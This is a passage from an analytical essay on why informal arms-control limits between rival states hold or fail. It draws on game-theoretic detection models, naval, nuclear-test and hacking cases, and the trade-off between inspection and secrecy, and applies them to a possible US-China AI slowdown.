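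Suppose each country earns 3 a year while both keep the limit. A country that breaks it alone earns 5, and the one still keeping it earns 0. Once both have broken it, each earns 1. Each country keeps the limit until it discovers a breach, then never keeps it again. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to each year relative to the year before, so if *d* is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent as much as the same gain now.

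A breach that stays hidden for *k* years earns the cheater 5 a year for *k* years and 1 a year from then on. Restraint pays when its total value is at least as high:

$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\ge\; \frac{5(1-d^k)+d^k}{1-d}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad d^k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If a lone breach is worth 9 instead of 5, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 3/4. The table shows the lowest value of *d* at which a government would keep the limit.

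| | Breach hidden for 1 year | Breach hidden for 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| A lone breach pays 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| A lone breach pays 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

For a limit to hold, a rival must detect a more tempting breach sooner. A government with a *d* of 0.9 would keep the limit even if a breach could stay hidden for six years, as long as the breach was worth only 5. If it was worth 9, the rival would have to notice within two years.

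The speed of detection and the other side's ability to respond in kind help to explain several of the cases. A captain who cuts off a foreign destroyer gains little, and the other crew notices immediately, so even a shortsighted government has reason to follow the naval rules. By contrast, investigators can take years to trace a hacker. Discovery also did not automatically hurt China, since the United States had no commercial hacking of its own to resume.

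An AI slowdown could be even harder to sustain. The formula assumes that a cheater earns less after discovery than under mutual restraint. If a secret program instead gave one country a lasting lead, so that it still earned at least 3 a year after its rival found out, that country would always gain more by cheating, however much its government cared about the future. Faster detection would help only if it came early enough to prevent that lead.

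### False alarms, politics and third countries

In this model nobody mistakes compliance for a breach, but in practice analysts often cannot be sure which they are seeing, as with the small seismic events near China's test site in 2020. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also leave false alarms out of their main model. They think a modest number would not change their conclusions, but that more would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

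In the repeated game, a 10 percent chance each year that a false alarm ends the limit has the same effect as multiplying *d* by 0.9. Without false alarms, a government with a *d* of 0.85 whose breach would stay hidden for three years (*k* = 3) keeps the limit, because *d*^*k* is about 0.61. The risk of false alarms lowers that figure to about 0.45, and the government cheats, since the limit will probably not last long anyway.

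A country can reduce this danger by complaining before it retaliates, as the two navies did through their attachés. A milder response deters cheating less, but it gives the other side a chance to explain.

Domestic politics can also shorten a limit's expected life. The calculation is the same if there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new government will abandon the limit. But political change can make agreement easier, too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026) summarizes Vaynman's argument that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can create opportunities for arms control.

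Politics also affects whether a government responds to a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington usually avoids confronting violations to protect the arms control process. Two of the cases suggest this is too simple. Eisenhower overlooked the Soviet tests of November 1958, but the halt lasted almost three more years. With SALT II, Washington spent years accusing Moscow of violations and then dropped the limits.

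The model also has only two countries. France tested its first bomb while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were observing a halt, and China's arsenal has grown outside the US-Russian limits. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns that facing two nuclear peers at once is a new problem for the United States, since forces that deter one may not be enough to deter both. If a third country's buildup lowers the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, the condition for restraint rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The condition is equally strict when a lone breach is worth 9, but here the value of a breach has not risen for either of the original rivals.

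### Limits that rivals reach without negotiating

Rivals can sometimes settle on a limit without discussing it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that such a limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind rather than in degree, because each side has to guess what the other will accept. In World War II, the main powers did not use poison gas against each other in battle. "No gas" was a simple rule, while a rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, both sides could recognize the difference between atomic weapons and all others, but no size of atomic bomb stood out as a natural maximum.

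Schelling adds that states may respect such a line partly because they cannot be sure of finding another one in time if somebody crosses it. This is a good reason to treat "no nuclear tests" with care. A limit of 500 tons would be easier to monitor, but two suspicious governments would have no particular reason to choose that number independently.

A number can stand out if a treaty has already used it. Both governments knew New START's ceilings well, so the ceilings were a convenient basis for Putin's offer in 2025. A ceiling of 10^26 operations for training AI models has no such history, and it would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. The promise that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons is closer to the kind of limit Schelling had in mind, because a machine either makes that decision or does not.

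Downs and Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as an attempt to change a rival's policy through behavior rather than diplomacy. They quote a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for the United States to temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, storing half its bombers and piling 20 meters of earth on top of half its missile silos. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent. The United States could have reversed these cuts, which the Soviet Union could hardly have missed.

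Most gestures can be misread. *Arms Races and Cooperation* lists four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, imperfect intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. The dispute over whether the Soviet SS-25 was a new missile was a problem of interpretation. A government that cannot restrain its own captains or hackers has a problem of control, and its rival may mistake their actions for official policy.

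Downs and Rocke used simulations to study how much this uncertainty matters. Two states begin by building weapons at the rate that suits each best, and one can offer a cooperative gesture. The other might respond in kind, continue its buildup, or answer with a smaller gesture. A state that removed 100 missiles and saw its rival remove 50 might well conclude that it had been cheated, even though the rival was only being careful.

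Downs and Rocke also had to decide how biased the states would be, and they note that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining "almost impossible," while a smaller one would have been "historically naive." If the result depends so heavily on perception, tacit bargaining should work best when states have little to interpret. The anti-satellite halt of the 1980s fits this pattern, because each side could see whether the other had attacked a target in orbit.

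Governments can remove some of the ambiguity by talking, even if they do not want a treaty. Around the end of the Cold War, Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) studied what it called reciprocal unilateral measures, in which each country takes its own steps and coordinates them with the other. The center thought detailed treaties might be too slow when countries could reduce their weapons quickly.

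### Monitoring that exposes military secrets

Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals often refuse better monitoring, even though it makes cheating less attractive. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns what else is there and how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes the least monitoring that would satisfy one side is more than the other can safely allow, so no deal is possible even though both would gain from one.

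Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off between transparency and security, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting a breach was. The country under suspicion could become more transparent until its rival would notice cheating at once. In the repeated game, that means reducing *k* to almost zero.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example of why a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programs. That office also protected Saddam's life, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. China's reluctance to allow seismic stations near its test site is likewise weak evidence of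 cheating.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided the need for inspections by limiting large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards. The same powers failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little ammunition and equipment Britain had, or what one of them called the "bareness of the cupboard."

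Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, are less impressed by the naval treaties. Citing other historians, they report that the Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20 percent and that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations. They also mention the giant battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the treaty limits had lapsed. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that small violations escaped notice. Spies could count ships but could not determine their weight. New START's warhead limit was similarly hard to verify after inspections stopped.

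Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The INF Treaty of 1987 instead gave inspectors access to a single missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Verifying an AI slowdown would probably require a similar device or procedure that confirmed how a company was using its chips without exposing its models and algorithms.

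Technologies with both civilian and military uses can worsen the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. If the civilian and military versions look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If the technology is in wide use, that access exposes more secrets. Nuclear plants have the first problem but not the second. The same plant can produce fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb, but it is separate from most other military activity, and many countries admit inspectors. Warships are common, but inspectors don't need close access to tell a battleship from a freighter.

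In the 1970s, peaceful spacecraft became harder to tell from weapons, and both armies and businesses started to depend on satellites. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. AI software has both problems to an even greater degree.

These features can change. Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites for the change. The missiles had also become easier to recognize, because the Soviet Union had started to put them in silos while its space rockets still used open launch pads.

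When a technology is too hard to inspect, rivals can try to limit what they do with it instead. A radar operator does not need to know the purpose of every spacecraft to see that a missile has destroyed one. This is the main practical advantage of a floor over a cap, but it disappears when the conduct is hidden, as with hacking or the removal of a human approval step from a weapon. Even when the conduct is visible, the rival learns of the breach only after the damage is done.

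### Which conditions mattered?

The cases suggest six conditions that might help a limit last: visible breaches, a clear line, a shared danger, little to gain from breakout, rough symmetry between the rivals, and a channel insulated from politics. Eight cases are too few to measure the effect of each condition, especially since some of the successful limits met several at once. But a limit that met a condition and still failed shows that the condition is not enough by itself.

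The understanding between the US and Soviet navies held partly because breaches were visible, and crews could report a violation the same day and name the ship. The Soviet nuclear tests of 1961 were also visible, but visibility does little to restrain a government that is willing to see both sides resume testing.

The terms of the truce over chips and rare earths are fairly clear because each government suspended specific published rules. The 1972 requirement that ships stay "well clear" of each other was much vaguer, yet the agreement has lasted for decades. The navies could use their yearly reviews to discuss what the phrase meant.

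A shared danger restrains two rivals only if neither expects the other to be more frightened by it. The American and Soviet navies both feared that a collision could escalate, which helped persuade the Soviet Union to negotiate before 1972. American and Chinese pilots have faced a similar danger off the Chinese coast, but China seems to have used it to put pressure on the United States.

Neither navy could win a lasting advantage by going back to ramming ships, so neither had much to gain from abandoning the limit. The same was true of SALT II in 1986, when the United States exceeded a ceiling with a single bomber and neither side rushed to build more. States may also lose little by abandoning a limit that is easy to keep. In *Emerging Themes in Nuclear Arms Control*, Ashton Carter goes beyond the condition that neither side has much to gain, requiring that each has given up hope of winning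 an advantage through all-out competition but fears that the other might win one. American and Chinese leaders fear each other's progress in AI, but neither government seems to have given up hope of winning.

The truce was symmetric, since each country could cut off something the other needed, whereas the hacking agreement was one-sided. The halt in nuclear testing is an exception to this pattern because it has lasted 30 years even though it protects an American lead. That lead gives Washington a reason to preserve the halt but does not explain China's restraint.

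A channel insulated from other disputes kept the US-Soviet naval reviews going after the invasion of Afghanistan, while China canceled its naval talks over a visit to Taiwan. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* explains that insulation is hard because officials who seem eager for arms control fear that the other side will demand concessions in an unrelated dispute, such as the war in Ukraine. But even after New START lost its data exchanges and consultative commission in 2023, both governments said they kept its limits for three more years. A channel probably matters more for rules of conduct, which produce frequent small disputes, than for caps on weapons that take years to build.

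Comparing understandings between the same countries is more informative than a tally across all eight cases. American and Chinese crews behaved professionally on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden but dangerously in encounters near China. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never agreed on inspections for underground nuclear tests, but in 1963 they quickly agreed to ban atmospheric tests, a ban that needed no inspectors. The 2025 truce has so far survived new provocations that might have ended a deal like the one on hacking. These comparisons are imperfect because the situations also differed in other ways, but they suggest that the most important conditions are being able to see a breach without inspectors and to respond in a way that hurts the other side. Even these conditions may not be enough when one country wants the other to leave the area altogether.

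### Would states have kept the limits anyway?

A limit can last without changing what states do. Downs and colleagues compare states to school orchestras, which may make few mistakes even if they rehearse less, as long as they choose easier music. States also choose their agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect somebody to keep breaking. If most states comply, it could mean that agreements restrain them, or that they agree only to what they would have done anyway. Simmons finds serious problems of this kind in almost all studies of how treaties influence states.

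Downs and colleagues were replying to scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly comply without threats. These scholars attributed most violations to unclear terms or a lack of capacity, and thought discussion was the best remedy. Their view fairly describes much of what happened at the yearly naval reviews. But the navies were not giving up anything they badly wanted, so their experience does not show that discussion would be enough to sustain an AI slowdown.

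Downs and colleagues separate easy agreements from hard ones by their depth of cooperation, meaning how far each agreement makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. By this standard SALT II was shallow, because it fitted both countries' existing plans. It required some cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. In an example from trade, Downs and colleagues imagine two countries with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of raising tariffs again for two periods can support a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of raising them forever can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because as cuts deepen, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating.

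The INF Treaty and START I are exceptions. Downs and colleagues accept that both required large reductions without much provision for enforcement, but doubt that they were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system was collapsing and would probably not have kept building weapons at its old rate. This argument is more convincing for START I, signed in 1991, than for the INF Treaty, signed four years earlier.

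The informal limits also vary in how much they require governments to give up. The anti-satellite pledge and the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use require little, since the governments that made them had little wish to do otherwise. The 1958 test moratorium required more, because military leaders on both sides wanted to continue testing. Today's halt on testing requires less of the United States, but it may still be a considerable sacrifice for China.

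Safety rules can look less effective than they are because governments tend to write them where encounters are already dangerous. Frequent incidents under the US-China rules therefore do not prove that the rules made no difference. A list of agreed limits also leaves out failed attempts, such as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the three rounds of anti-satellite talks. Those failures suggest that governments often reject limits they cannot monitor. If so, the limits left to study are mostly those that were easier to monitor.

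The best evidence of restraint therefore comes from times when someone wanted to break a limit and did not. In 1985 Reagan had the navy dismantle a missile submarine to stay within a treaty he disliked. The US Air Force gave up an anti-satellite missile it wanted to keep testing. American and Soviet commanders dropped certain practices after the other side complained. In November 2026, China extended its suspensions even after the new American chip rule, although it may have done so mainly to protect its own trade.

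No comparable episode has tested the 2022 anti-satellite pledge or the promises about military AI. The human-control rule would pass a real test if a military kept requiring a person's approval after finding that the wait was making it lose battles.
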